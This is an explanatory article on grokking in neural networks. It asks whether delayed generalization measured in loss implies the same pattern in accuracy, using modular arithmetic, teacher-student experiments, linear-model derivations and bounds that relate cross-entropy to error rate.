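# Grokking in accuracy and grokking in loss: whether one implies the other, and which to study

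## What grokking is, and what the loss and accuracy curves measure

Grokking, or delayed generalization, sometimes occurs when neural networks are trained. A network fits its training data early but does well on unseen data only much later, sometimes after hundreds of times as many training steps. Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI named the pattern in *Grokking* (2022), taking the word "grok" from a novel by Robert Heinlein.

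Researchers usually show grokking as a late jump in accuracy, the share of answers that a network gets right. But networks train on a loss, a number that penalizes predictions according to how wrong they are, and a run's loss curve can look quite different from its accuracy curve. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argued that grokking in the loss implies grokking in accuracy, but not vice versa, and that researchers should therefore study the loss.

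### Division modulo 97

Power and colleagues trained small networks to complete tables of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation such as addition or division. Their best-known run uses division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with hours numbered 0 to 96, where counting past 96 returns to 0. Dividing a by b means finding the number c for which c × b equals a on this clock. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which is 1 on the clock. The full table has 9,312 entries, because there are 97 choices for a and 96 for b, which can't be 0.

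The researchers picked a random half of the entries as training data, which the network learns from, and kept the other half as test data, which they call validation data. The network was a two-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind current language models. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6, or even that the symbols were numbers. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, where the solver works out the missing entries from the ones on the page.

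Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Memorizing its half of the table would not have let the network fill in the other half, so by the end it had found some regularity that holds across the table.

Delays like this were typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize in the time allowed. With larger training sets, the two curves were closer together. For another table, the composition of permutations of five objects, the researchers varied the share of entries used for training. When that share was around 25–30%, a 1% decrease in the training data increased the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%.

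An appendix to the paper shows the loss curves for the division run, which have a different shape from the accuracy curves. Test loss rises from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling. Through most of the long plateau in test accuracy, the network's predictions on the test data were therefore getting worse as measured by the loss it was trained on, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Power and colleagues note this mismatch. In some of their runs, they saw test loss fall a second time but saw no dip and recovery in accuracy.

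### What a network trains on

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. The training loss is the average penalty over the n training examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here w stands for the weights, f(xᵢ; w) is the prediction for example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for one prediction. Gradient descent computes the direction in which changing the weights would raise L fastest, then moves them a small step in the opposite direction. Thousands of these steps lower the training loss. The test loss is the same average over the test data. Researchers use it only to monitor the network's progress, not to adjust the weights.

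Many runs add weight decay, which shrinks all the weights by a small fraction at every step. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, give a simple account of how this can set the length of the delay. Suppose a network starts with large weights, of overall size w₀, while the solutions that generalize have a smaller size w_c. Once the network fits its training data, the loss hardly pushes on the weights any more, and only the decay still acts. Their size then shrinks as w₀e^(−γt), where γ is the strength of the decay and t is time, and it reaches w_c at

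t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on a teacher-student task, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a second, fixed network (the teacher). The time the student took to fit the training data did not depend on the decay γ. The time it took to do well on the test data was inversely proportional to γ, as the formula predicts, so halving γ doubles that time.

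Weight decay is not necessary for grokking. Power and colleagues used it in most of their experiments but left it out of the division run. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows mathematically that grokking can occur without weight decay in a small model with one weak but informative input and many uninformative ones.

For tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, or classes, the usual loss is cross-entropy. The network outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right class. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is right and 2.41 if the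 third is.

In the division task, a network that spread its probability evenly over all 97 answers would have a loss of ln 97, about 4.57. If a network instead gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, its loss on that example is much higher, about 13.8. Confident mistakes like this can raise the test loss while test accuracy stays near 1%, the level expected from guessing.

The other common penalty is squared error, the squared difference between prediction and target. It suits tasks with numerical answers, but researchers also use it for classification, setting the target to 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Kumar and colleagues trained their own modular arithmetic network this way. The loss is then zero only when the outputs are exactly 1 and 0, so a network can classify every example correctly and still have some loss.

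A plotted loss may leave out the weight decay that also acted on the network during training. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023), an illustrated explainer from Google, plots only the cross-entropy. In one of its runs, the training loss rises slightly before the network generalizes, because weight decay shrinks the weights even though this worsens the fit.

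### Two ways to score accuracy

Accuracy depends only on whether each prediction is right or wrong, not on the size of the error. In classification, a prediction is correct if the right class has the highest logit. Doubling all three logits in the example above would leave accuracy unchanged, since their order stays the same, but the loss would fall from 0.41 to 0.14 if the first class is right and rise from 2.41 to 4.14 if the third is.

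A tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change which examples a network gets right, so accuracy gives gradient descent no direction to follow. That is why networks train on a loss instead.

Tasks with numerical answers have no highest-scoring class. If the target is 0.500 and the network predicts 0.509, somebody has to decide whether that is close enough. Liu and colleagues faced this in their teacher-student task and counted a prediction as correct if its error was below 0.01. Written out, such a threshold accuracy is

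A = (1/n) Σ 1[|f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| ≤ θ]

where θ is the cut-off and the bracket contributes 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (Whether an error exactly at the cut-off counts makes no practical difference.) At θ = 0.01 a prediction of 0.509 passes and one of 0.511 fails, although their squared errors, 0.000081 and 0.000121, are both tiny. In the division task there is one right answer, and nobody has to choose how near to it a network must come. With a cut-off, the accuracy curve depends on a number that the researcher picked.

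### Delay and suddenness

Accounts of grokking tend to conflate its delay with its suddenness. The delay is the time between good performance on the training data and good performance on the test data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), for example, measures it from the first pass through the data with 99% training accuracy to the first with 98% accuracy on held-out data. Suddenness is how steeply the test curve climbs once it starts to rise. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that the definition of grokking is not strict, and that a long gap, near-perfect training performance and an abrupt jump each make a run look more "grokking-like" to researchers. Some researchers don't require a jump. The theorems of Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, concern an early fit to the training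 data, a long stretch of poor generalization and an eventual fall in test error, however gradual.

A network can generalize late without generalizing suddenly. When Liu and colleagues trained a network to judge film reviews, starting from unusually large weights, it overfitted within about 100 steps and did not begin to generalize until around step 1,000, but the rise was less sharp than in modular arithmetic. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) measured both delay and sharpness in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*. They fitted the same S-shaped function to the training and test accuracy curves, using the midpoint of each as the time of its jump and the slope there as its sharpness. They applied this to a linear teacher-student task, scored with a cut-off, and to a small network that had to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. In both tasks, the rise in test accuracy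 became gentler as the delay grew relative to the time needed to fit the training data, so a longer delay need not mean a sharper jump.

The rise in test accuracy looks sudden partly because Power and colleagues plotted their division run on a logarithmic time axis, where steps 100,000 to 1,000,000 take up no more room than steps 100 to 1,000. On a linear axis, the rise could fill as much as nine tenths of the plot and might look more like a slope than a jump. The delay would still be clear, since the network fits the training data in fewer than 1,000 steps and test accuracy starts to rise only around step 100,000.

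Loss, like accuracy, can change suddenly. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on 30-digit strings of ones and zeros, where the answer depends only on the first three digits. Its test loss dropped sharply, while most of its weights moved smoothly from a memorizing solution to a general one.

### Two definitions and two claims

Many descriptions of grokking also switch measures partway through. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), for example, describes how a model often reaches near-zero training *loss* and much later abruptly improves in test *accuracy*. This is harmless for most purposes, but it obscures whether a run that groks by one measure also groks by the other. Kumar and colleagues treat the two measures separately in an appendix to their paper.

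The paper defines grokking in accuracy as a sharp rise in test accuracy long after a comparable rise in training accuracy. The division run is the standard example. In grokking in loss, the training loss falls while the test loss stays level or rises, and the test loss falls only later. According to the paper, the test loss usually rises at first and ends low but above zero. The abstract uses a looser definition, which requires only that the training loss decrease much earlier than the test loss. A run whose test loss fell slowly from the start might meet that definition, but it would fail the one in the appendix, which is the basis for the paper's claims about the two measures.

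Kumar and colleagues' appendix has some slips and makes sense only alongside its figures. In defining grokking in accuracy, they write that test loss stays flat and then "rises to perfect". They must mean test accuracy, since a perfect loss is a low one and the plot they refer to shows accuracy. They later write that test loss decreases during memorization, which contradicts their own definition of grokking in loss. They should have written that it increases, because they say in the same passage that the early weight changes are counterproductive for the test set, as the loss plot shows.

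The appendix describes the relation between the definitions of grokking in accuracy and grokking in loss in two ways. It plots one modular arithmetic run as both accuracy and loss and calls the definitions equivalent, but a page later it calls grokking in loss the stronger condition. These claims cannot both hold in general. The rest of the appendix fits the reading that the two patterns coincide in modular arithmetic, while across all tasks grokking in loss implies grokking in accuracy but not the reverse.

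That leaves two claims to test:

- If a run groks in loss, it also groks in accuracy.
- A run can grok in accuracy without grokking in loss.

The claim that grokking in loss implies grokking in accuracy covers every run, so it would be refuted by a single run in which test loss falls late but test accuracy does not rise late and sharply. Runs that show both patterns, like the one Kumar and colleagues plot, are consistent with the claim but cannot establish it. One example is enough to show that the converse fails, and Kumar and colleagues offer the teacher-student task of Liu and colleagues, where accuracy depends on a cut-off. Neither claim is quite precise, because Kumar and colleagues give no figure for how long the delay must be or how sharp the rise, and the answer may also change with the rule for counting a prediction as correct.

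## How a cut-off on prediction error can produce a jump in accuracy

The claim that a run can grok in accuracy without grokking in loss is based on tasks with numerical answers. In these tasks, the researcher chooses a cut-off for how large the prediction error can be before an answer counts as wrong, and that choice can determine whether accuracy rises late in training.

A proposition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, covers the simplest case, in which a benchmark reports 1 if a score has reached a cut-off and 0 if it has not. The reported number then jumps from 0 to 1 even if the score improves smoothly. Accuracy is an average of many such results, one per example. It jumps if the examples pass the cut-off together and climbs gradually if they pass it at different times.

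For grokking, the errors on the test data also have to reach the cut-off later than the errors on the training data.

### The teacher-student experiment

The task comes from Liu and colleagues. The teacher and student networks have the same design, with five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and five outputs, but they start from different random weights. The hidden units use tanh, a smooth function that flattens out at −1 and 1. The teacher's outputs are the correct answers for 100 random training inputs and 100 random test inputs.

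Before training, the researchers multiplied every weight in the student by the same factor, either 2 or 0.5. They then trained it for 100,000 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and scored accuracy with a cut-off of 0.01.

With the initial weights halved, the student generalized quickly at every strength of weight decay tested. With them doubled instead, the student failed to generalize without weight decay. It generalized late, which is the grokking pattern, with a decay of 0.03, and sooner with a decay of 1.

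Some of the evidence that large weights cause the delay does not depend on a cut-off. Liu and colleagues trained students at many overall weight sizes, holding the size constant during each run. The training loss ended near zero at the standard size and every larger one. The test loss was lowest near the standard size and higher at smaller and larger sizes. A student with doubled weights can therefore fit its training data and still have a noticeably higher test loss.

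### One run under several cut-offs

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment as another example of grokking and showed that they could remove or lengthen the delay by changing the scale of the student's output. They set the cut-off for these plots at 0.001, ten times stricter than the original, though they describe one of the curves as exactly the earlier experiment.

Later in the same appendix, they used the task to warn that the choice of cut-off θ can determine whether accuracy shows grokking. They plotted the accuracy of a single run several times, changing only θ, and grokking appeared in some of the plots but not others. The weights and predictions at each step were the same in every plot, so the difference came entirely from the scoring.

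They then found the losses from this task unremarkable, with the training loss tracking the test loss throughout. They consider the grokking in the accuracy plots a mirage that comes from trying many cut-offs and picking one that gives a striking picture. The task is their counterexample because test accuracy rises late under some cut-offs, but the test loss never stalls or climbs while the training loss falls.

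The sweep over cut-offs shows that the choice of θ can make grokking appear or disappear. The evidence about the loss is weaker, because Kumar and colleagues judge the two loss curves by eye and do not measure the distance between them. Even if the loss curves are "tracking" each other, the training and test errors must differ in distribution for a cut-off to magnify that difference into a gap in accuracy. If the two distributions were the same at every step, equal shares of both would fall within any cut-off, and the two accuracy curves would coincide whatever θ was.

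The paper is also inconsistent about this task. Another appendix presents the task's loss curves as an example of grokking, on the grounds that the criterion is delayed generalization rather than the shape of the curves.

### A linear model with an exact solution

The magnifying effect of a cut-off is easiest to see in a model simple enough to solve on paper. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2024) reduces the teacher-student task to a minimal form. Each input x is a list of d independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The student does the same with its own weights, which training adjusts. The simplest version has one output, no hidden layers and no weight decay.

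Write T for the teacher's weights, S for the student's, and D = S − T for the difference between them, the error vector. On input x, the student's answer is wrong by D·x. The average of the squared error over the N training examples is the training loss, and the average over all possible inputs is the test loss:

L_train = DᵀΣD

L_test = DᵀD

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, a d × d table of how much they vary in each direction and how they vary together. It does not appear in the test loss because the variance over all possible inputs is 1 in every direction. Both losses are therefore squared lengths of the same vector D, and they differ only in how heavily they weight each direction.

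The natural directions to use are the eigenvectors of Σ. Along each of them the training inputs have a certain variance, the eigenvalue ν. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient descent step, the error along that direction shrinks as e^(−2ηνt) over t steps. (This treats the steps as continuous, which is accurate when η is small.) Squaring the errors and averaging over all d directions gives

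L_train = average of ν e^(−4ηνt)

L_test = average of e^(−4ηνt)

These formulas assume that D starts with a squared length of 1, spread evenly over the eigenvectors. This is a good approximation for random weights in many dimensions.

An example with two directions shows where the lag comes from. Let one have ν = 1 and the other ν = 0.01, with half of the squared error in each, and let η = 0.01. After 100 steps, the error in the first direction is almost gone, while the error in the second has hardly changed. The training loss has fallen by 97% because the second direction has little weight in it. The test loss, which weights both directions equally, has fallen by only 51%.

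With many dimensions, the eigenvalues follow a known pattern, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. It depends only on λ = d/N, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. When λ is below 1, the eigenvalues lie between (1 − √λ)² and (1 + √λ)², with density

p(ν) = √((λ₊ − ν)(ν − λ₋)) / (2πλν)

where λ₋ and λ₊ are those two limits. At λ = 0.1, with ten examples per dimension, they run from 0.47 to 1.73, so the student learns every direction at a similar speed. At λ = 0.9 they run from 0.0026 to 3.80, and some directions take more than a thousand times as long as others. When λ exceeds 1, there are fewer examples than dimensions. A share 1 − 1/λ of the eigenvalues is then exactly zero, the training data carry no information about those directions, and the test loss can never fall below that share. At λ = 1.5 it gets stuck at a third of its starting value.

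The two losses also obey a simple relation:

dL_test/dt = −4η L_train

The test loss falls at a rate proportional to the training loss, so it falls very slowly once the student fits its training data. The test loss never rises, because the training loss is never negative.

### From loss to accuracy

Because the inputs are normally distributed, so is the error D·x. Its mean is 0 and its variance is L, the training loss on training examples and the test loss on test examples. (The paper calls L the standard deviation, but its accuracy formula correctly uses L as the variance.) Levi and colleagues place their cut-off ε on the squared error, so an answer is correct if its error lies between −√ε and √ε. The share of a normal distribution that falls in this range is

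A = erf(√(ε/2L))

where erf is the error function, a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. Accuracy thus depends only on the ratio of the cut-off to the loss:

| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 ε | 2.5% |
| 100 ε | 8% |
| 10 ε | 25% |
| ε | 68% |
| ε/4 | 95% |
| ε/10 | 99.8% |

When the loss is far above the cut-off, even a large reduction barely raises accuracy. A 90% fall in loss, from 1,000 ε to 100 ε, raises accuracy by less than six percentage points. A later fall from 10 ε to ε/4 raises it from 25% to 95%.

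### The length of the delay

Levi and colleagues define the grokking time as the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy reaching 95%, which happens when each loss reaches ε/4. Late in training, only the slowest directions still matter. Their eigenvalues are close to (1 − √λ)², so both losses shrink roughly as e^(−4η(1−√λ)²t), and the test loss is 1/(1 − √λ)² times as large as the training loss. The delay is the time the test loss needs to make up that factor. An exponential that decays at rate r takes ln(k)/r steps to shrink by a factor k, which gives

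Δt = ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

At λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, 1 − √λ is 0.684. The test loss ends up only 2.1 times as large as the training loss, and the delay is 0.380/(0.02 × 0.468), or about 41 steps. At λ = 0.9 and the same η, 1 − √λ is 0.0513. The test loss ends up 380 times as large as the training loss, and the delay is 2.97/(0.02 × 0.00263), or about 56,400 steps. The two cases differ only in the amount of training data per input dimension.

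The formula becomes exact only as the cut-off ε approaches zero, and it converges slowly. At ε = 0.001, the value used in most of the paper's experiments, solving the two loss equations directly gives delays of about 23 and 20,500 steps. The second delay is still far longer than the first, but it is little more than a third of what the formula gives.

In the run with λ = 0.9 and a cut-off of ε = 0.001, training accuracy reaches 95% at about step 2,400. By then the test loss has fallen by 98%, from 1 to 0.022. But 0.022 is still 22 times the cut-off, and test accuracy is only 17%. It reaches 25% at about step 4,500 and 95% at about step 22,900. The loss curve shows that the student made most of its progress early and then refined its weights ever more slowly. Someone who saw only the accuracy curves might conclude instead that it had memorized its training data and learned the task much later.

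Levi and colleagues trained student models with 1,000 input dimensions, and the measured loss and accuracy curves closely matched the calculated ones, with no fitted parameters.

### Moving the cut-off

The cut-off isn't used in the equations that update the weights, so a researcher could choose it after training. The test loss falls smoothly past ε/4 without speeding up, and Levi and colleagues write that "nothing particularly interesting is happening at this threshold". They conclude that grokking in this setting is an artifact of the definition of accuracy, not a transition from memorization to understanding.

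The same equations show what a sweep over cut-offs does to a single run. The table below solves them for λ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, with the loss curves identical in every row:

| Cut-off ε on squared error | Largest error that passes | Step at which training accuracy reaches 95% | Step at which test accuracy reaches 95% | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23 | 98 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 130 | 2,100 | 2,000 |
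| 0.01 | 0.1 | 590 | 10,000 | 9,400 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 2,400 | 22,900 | 20,500 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 31,400 | 74,100 | 42,600 |

The delay in steps grows as the cut-off gets stricter. But researchers usually plot grokking on a logarithmic time axis, where the length of the delay depends on the ratio of the two times. That ratio is about 4 for the loosest cut-off, 17 for the next two, 9 at ε = 0.001 and 2.4 for the strictest, so the plateau in test accuracy would look longest at the intermediate cut-offs and much shorter at either end. These figures don't carry over to the student of Liu and colleagues, which is not linear, but they show how one unremarkable pair of loss curves can look like grokking under some cut-offs and not others.

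Scaling the student's initial weights has the same effect as moving the cut-off. Multiplying them by k, with the teacher unchanged, increases the squared length of D at the start by a factor of (1 + k²)/2. Because the model is linear, both losses are larger by that factor at every later step. Accuracy depends only on ε/L, so this is equivalent to keeping the old weights and dividing the cut-off by the same factor. Doubling the weights, as Liu and colleagues did, multiplies the losses by 2.5 and is equivalent to lowering a cut-off of 0.001 to 0.0004. At λ = 0.9, the delay lengthens from 20,500 steps to about 24,900 because the student starts further from the teacher but learns each direction at the same rate.

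The number of outputs also affects how sharply accuracy rises. With one output, errors vary a lot from example to example, so the examples pass the cut-off at very different times. As the loss falls from 1.5 ε to ε/1.5, accuracy rises from 59% to 78%. With 50 outputs, the squared error on each example is an average over 50 numbers and varies much less. The same fall in loss then raises accuracy from about 3% to 99%. Nearly all the examples cross the cut-off together, so this case is close to the proposition about a single score.

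Adding outputs also slows learning in this model, which at first lengthens the delay. But the starting weights are smaller when there are more outputs, so the average error starts smaller. Levi and colleagues found the longest delay at around 50 outputs in their example. With very many outputs, the student passes the cut-off shortly after training starts, before it has learned much, and the delay disappears.

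A cut-off can also determine whether a run appears to generalize. With a little weight decay, neither loss goes to zero, because the decay keeps pulling the student away from the teacher's weights. For λ below 1, the test loss levels off at 1/(1 − λ)² times the level of the training loss, or 100 times at λ = 0.9. If the cut-off is well above both levels, the run appears to generalize late. If it is between them, only training accuracy ever becomes nearly perfect.

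### The gap that remains in the loss

"Artifact" is a fair word for the jump in accuracy, but it doesn't cover everything that happens in the model. At step 2,400 in the λ = 0.9 run, the test loss is almost 90 times as large as the training loss. The student really does fit its training data long before it does equally well on new data, and no choice of scoring rule creates that lag. (Whether a definition based on loss should count such a lag as grokking is a separate matter.)

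Xu and colleagues point out that the derivation by Levi and colleagues lacks formal guarantees, and they prove their own results on the gap for linear models with more adjustable weights than training examples. In such a model, the data constrain only some directions of the error vector, and only weight decay shrinks the rest. In their simplest case, the teacher always outputs zero and the student has to learn to do the same. The training loss falls at a speed set by the data, while the test loss eventually falls as (1 − ηγ)^(2t), where η is the learning rate, γ is the strength of the decay and t is the number of steps. With η = 1 and γ = 0.00001, as in one of their runs, the test loss takes about 35,000 steps to halve. Weakening the decay can make the delay arbitrarily long. The proof refers only to losses.

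Xu and colleagues also scored one of their simulations both by error and by accuracy, counting a prediction as correct if its squared error was at most 0.01. The familiar long plateau appeared when they used accuracy. In their model, then, the cut-off changes how the delay looks, but they can prove that the delay exists without it.

The other limit is that the formula for accuracy relies on the distribution of errors keeping the same shape. In the linear model, the errors always follow a normal distribution and only its width changes, so the loss determines accuracy completely. Levi and colleagues call this a useful peculiarity of the model. In general, two students with the same loss can have very different accuracies. Suppose there are 100 test examples, and a prediction counts as correct if its error is smaller than 0.01. One student is off by 0.02 on every example, and the other is exactly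 right on 99 and off by 0.2 on the last. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0004, but the first has an accuracy of 0% and the second 99%. In a network whose error distribution changes shape during training, a late rise in accuracy could reflect a real change in which examples it gets right, even if the average loss moved smoothly.

For this reason the linear model can't fully explain the experiment by Liu and colleagues, although Levi and colleagues apply their conclusion to it. The experiment has five inputs and 100 training examples, so λ is 0.05. A linear student with that much data would have a test loss at most 1.7 times its training loss, and almost no delay. The actual student has more than 11,000 adjustable numbers, doubled initial weights and, in the run that grokked, weight decay. The long delay must come mainly from these differences. Levi and colleagues found that their equations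 describe some networks with a wide hidden layer of tanh units quite well. But they present this result as preliminary, and such networks behave almost linearly when the layer is wide enough.

A linear model can also show delayed generalization without any cut-off on the size of the error. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) trained a linear model on two examples, with squared error and weight decay, and scored it by whether its output had the right sign. They gave it one informative input, x, and three distracting ones, x², x³ and sin(100x), and started it with almost all of its weight on the distracting inputs. Test accuracy stayed well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then caught up. Without weight decay they saw no grokking. Scoring by sign still uses a threshold at zero, but the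 researcher has no tolerance to tune because the task sets that threshold, just as classification sets the rule of picking the highest-scoring class.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar-Sinay later studied logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, on data that a straight boundary can almost separate. The model can overfit for an arbitrarily long time before it generalizes, and the test loss itself does not fall steadily along the way.

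## What accuracy and loss reveal about each other in classification

In classification, the researcher has no cut-off to choose, and accuracy and loss both depend on the logits, so simple arithmetic shows which values of the two can occur together. A very low average loss guarantees high accuracy, and a very high one guarantees some mistakes. In between, there is often a wide range in which the loss puts no limit on accuracy.

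### The loss on a single example

Suppose a network assigns probability p to the correct class. If it gets the example wrong, counting a tie as wrong, some other class has probability at least p. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so p is at most 1/2, and the cross-entropy −ln p is at least ln 2, about 0.693.

If the network classifies an example correctly, p is the highest of the K class probabilities, so it is at least 1/K and the cross-entropy is at most ln K. In the division task, which has 97 classes, this bound is about 4.57.

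A loss between ln 2 and ln K can occur with a right or a wrong answer. Suppose the right class in the division task has a probability of 0.3. The network is right if the other 96 classes share the remaining 0.7 evenly, but wrong if one of them has a probability of 0.4. The loss is 1.20 either way, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the right class.

With two classes, ln K equals ln 2, so this middle range disappears and an answer is right exactly when its loss is below ln 2. Accuracy is then the share of losses below a cut-off, much like threshold accuracy in tasks with numerical answers, except that the task fixes the cut-off.

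### Bounds on the error rate

Let L be the average cross-entropy over a set of examples and E the error rate, the share that the network gets wrong. Each mistake adds at least ln 2 to the total loss and each correct answer adds at least 0. So L is at least E ln 2, which gives

E ≤ L/ln 2

Each wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.693, so a test loss of 0.0693 guarantees an accuracy of at least 90%, and a loss of 0.00693 guarantees at least 99%. The division task has 4,656 test entries, so a single mistake adds at least 0.693/4,656, or about 0.00015, to the average loss. If the test loss is lower than that, every answer must be right. Once the loss reaches 0.693, the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

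A bound in the other direction needs one more piece of information. Suppose that no example has a loss above some number M, where M is greater than ln K. Each mistake then adds at most M and each correct answer at most ln K, so L is at most EM + (1 − E) ln K. Solving for E gives

E ≥ (L − ln K)/(M − ln K)

For example, addition modulo 113 has 113 classes, and ln 113 is 4.73. If the average loss is 20 and no example has a loss above 40, the error rate is at least 15.27/35.27, or 43%, so accuracy is at most 57%.

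The guaranteed error rate depends heavily on the cap M. If the largest loss were 400 instead of 40, the same average would guarantee an error rate of only 4%. With no cap, an average above ln K guarantees just one mistake, because a single example could account for most of the total. A researcher who has saved the loss on every test example can find M directly. Otherwise, a limit on the logits can provide the cap. If no wrong class's logit exceeds the right class's by more than g, the loss on any example is at most g + ln K, and the bound becomes E ≥ (L − ln K)/g. As logits grow during training, g can grow too, and then the same average loss guarantees fewer mistakes.

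Neither bound can be improved without further information. A network can get arbitrarily close to the upper bound on errors if its wrong answers are near-ties between two classes and its right answers are almost certain. It gets close to the lower bound if every wrong answer has a loss of M and every right answer is only slightly more probable than each of the other 96 or 112 classes.

For the division task, an average test loss anywhere from 0.69 to 4.57 is consistent with any test accuracy from 0% to 100%, since every example could have exactly that loss and still be either right or wrong. In a two-class task, the loss on a single example determines whether it is right, but the average loss still only loosely bounds accuracy. With an average loss of 0.5, a model could make no mistakes, if it always gives the right class a probability of 0.61, or get almost 72% of examples wrong, if its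 wrong answers are near-ties and its right ones are certain.

### Squared error

Similar reasoning works for squared error, with targets of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Suppose the network misclassifies an example, giving the right class an output of a and a wrong class an output of b, where b is at least as large as a. These two outputs alone contribute (1 − a)² + b² to the squared error. This sum is smallest when both outputs are 1/2, where it equals 1/2.

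If L is the squared error summed over all outputs and averaged over examples, it follows that

E ≤ 2L

Some researchers average over the K outputs instead of summing. The bound is then E ≤ 2KL, so a small loss may guarantee little about accuracy. With 113 classes, a network with an averaged squared error of 0.001 could still get 22.6% of the examples wrong.

A network can have a high squared error without making any mistakes, because its raw outputs can overshoot their targets. If it outputs 10 for the right class, where the target is 1, and 0 for the rest, its answer is correct and its squared error is 81. Squared error can give a lower bound on the error rate only if the outputs are limited in some way.

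### Large changes in one measure only

The bounds allow accuracy to change completely while the loss barely moves. If a two-class classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.49 on every test example, its accuracy is 0% and its loss is 0.713. If training then raises each probability to 0.51, accuracy jumps to 100%, while the loss falls by less than 6%, to 0.673. That fall would be barely visible on a plot whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 5.

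The loss can also change a lot while accuracy stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a case in which the probability of the right class rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example, but a wrong class stays slightly ahead. Accuracy remains zero, while the cross-entropy falls from 4.61 to 0.80. The network has therefore learned something substantial about the task that accuracy doesn't reflect.

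In that case all the examples improve together, but a few examples can have a similar effect on the average loss. Suppose a network gets 98% of its test examples right, with a loss of 0.01 on each, and the other 2% wrong, with a loss of 50 on each. If the loss on the wrong answers falls from 50 to 5, the probability of the right class rises from about 2 in 10²² to only 0.7%, and the answers are still wrong. The average loss falls about ninefold, from 1.01 to 0.11, while accuracy stays at 98%.

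A network can also become more confident in answers it already gets right. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses this to explain why training continues after a network classifies all its training data correctly. The cross-entropy on those examples is still above zero, so gradient descent can keep lowering it, and the weights keep moving. According to the paper, this movement can eventually bring the weights to a region where the loss on held-out data is low as well. Training accuracy stays at 100% throughout, so it doesn't show the change.

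### Comparing two classifiers

A classifier with a lower loss than another can still make more mistakes. Suppose classifier A gives the right class a probability of 0.51 on every example of a two-class task, while classifier B gives it 0.99 on nine examples out of ten and 0.01 on the tenth. B has a lower loss than A (0.47 versus 0.67) but also a lower accuracy (90% versus 100%).

Only a loss that amounts to counting mistakes avoids this problem. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, show that for a loss to rank classifiers in the same order as their error rates on any data, the loss on each example must be a constant that depends only on the label, plus a fixed penalty if the answer is wrong.

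The reason is the same dilution that favors B over A. Suppose a loss penalizes confident right answers less than hesitant ones, and one classifier is confidently right on all but one of N examples while another is hesitantly right on all N. If N is large enough, the single mistake hardly affects the average, and the first classifier has the lower loss. To rule this out, the loss has to be the same for every right answer with a given label. A similar comparison shows that it must also be the same for every wrong answer. But gradient descent can't use such a loss, just as it can't use accuracy, so any loss that is useful for training a network will sometimes be lower for the less accurate of two classifiers.

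Classical theory gives a weaker guarantee for losses such as cross-entropy. If the expected loss approaches the lowest value any function could achieve, the error rate also approaches its lowest possible value. Le and colleagues point out that the classifier with the lower loss can still be the less accurate of two. The guarantee also depends on allowing every possible function. They cite a 2012 result by Ben-David and colleagues on linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. For convex losses, a family that includes cross-entropy, the linear classifier with the lowest loss can be wrong almost all the time even when another linear classifier is almost always right.

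Le and colleagues mainly study robustness, meaning how well a classifier performs when its inputs are changed in the most damaging way within a set limit. A classifier that makes no mistakes under the worst such changes can still have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than one that gets nearly everything wrong. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they found pairs of trained networks in which the network with the lower estimated worst-case loss had the higher estimated worst-case error.

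*Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) gives an example without any perturbation, using a network trained to tell melanomas from benign skin lesions. The network made many predictions for each test image, each with a different random selection of its units switched off, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. As they averaged more predictions, the cross-entropy clearly fell, including on the images that the full ensemble got wrong, but accuracy over the whole test set showed no clear trend.

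Averaging has this effect on the loss because −ln p is convex, meaning its graph curves upward. If two predictions give the right class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, with a mean of 0.65. The averaged probability is 0.6, which has a loss of 0.51. But averaging can turn a right answer into a wrong one as easily as the reverse, so the lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

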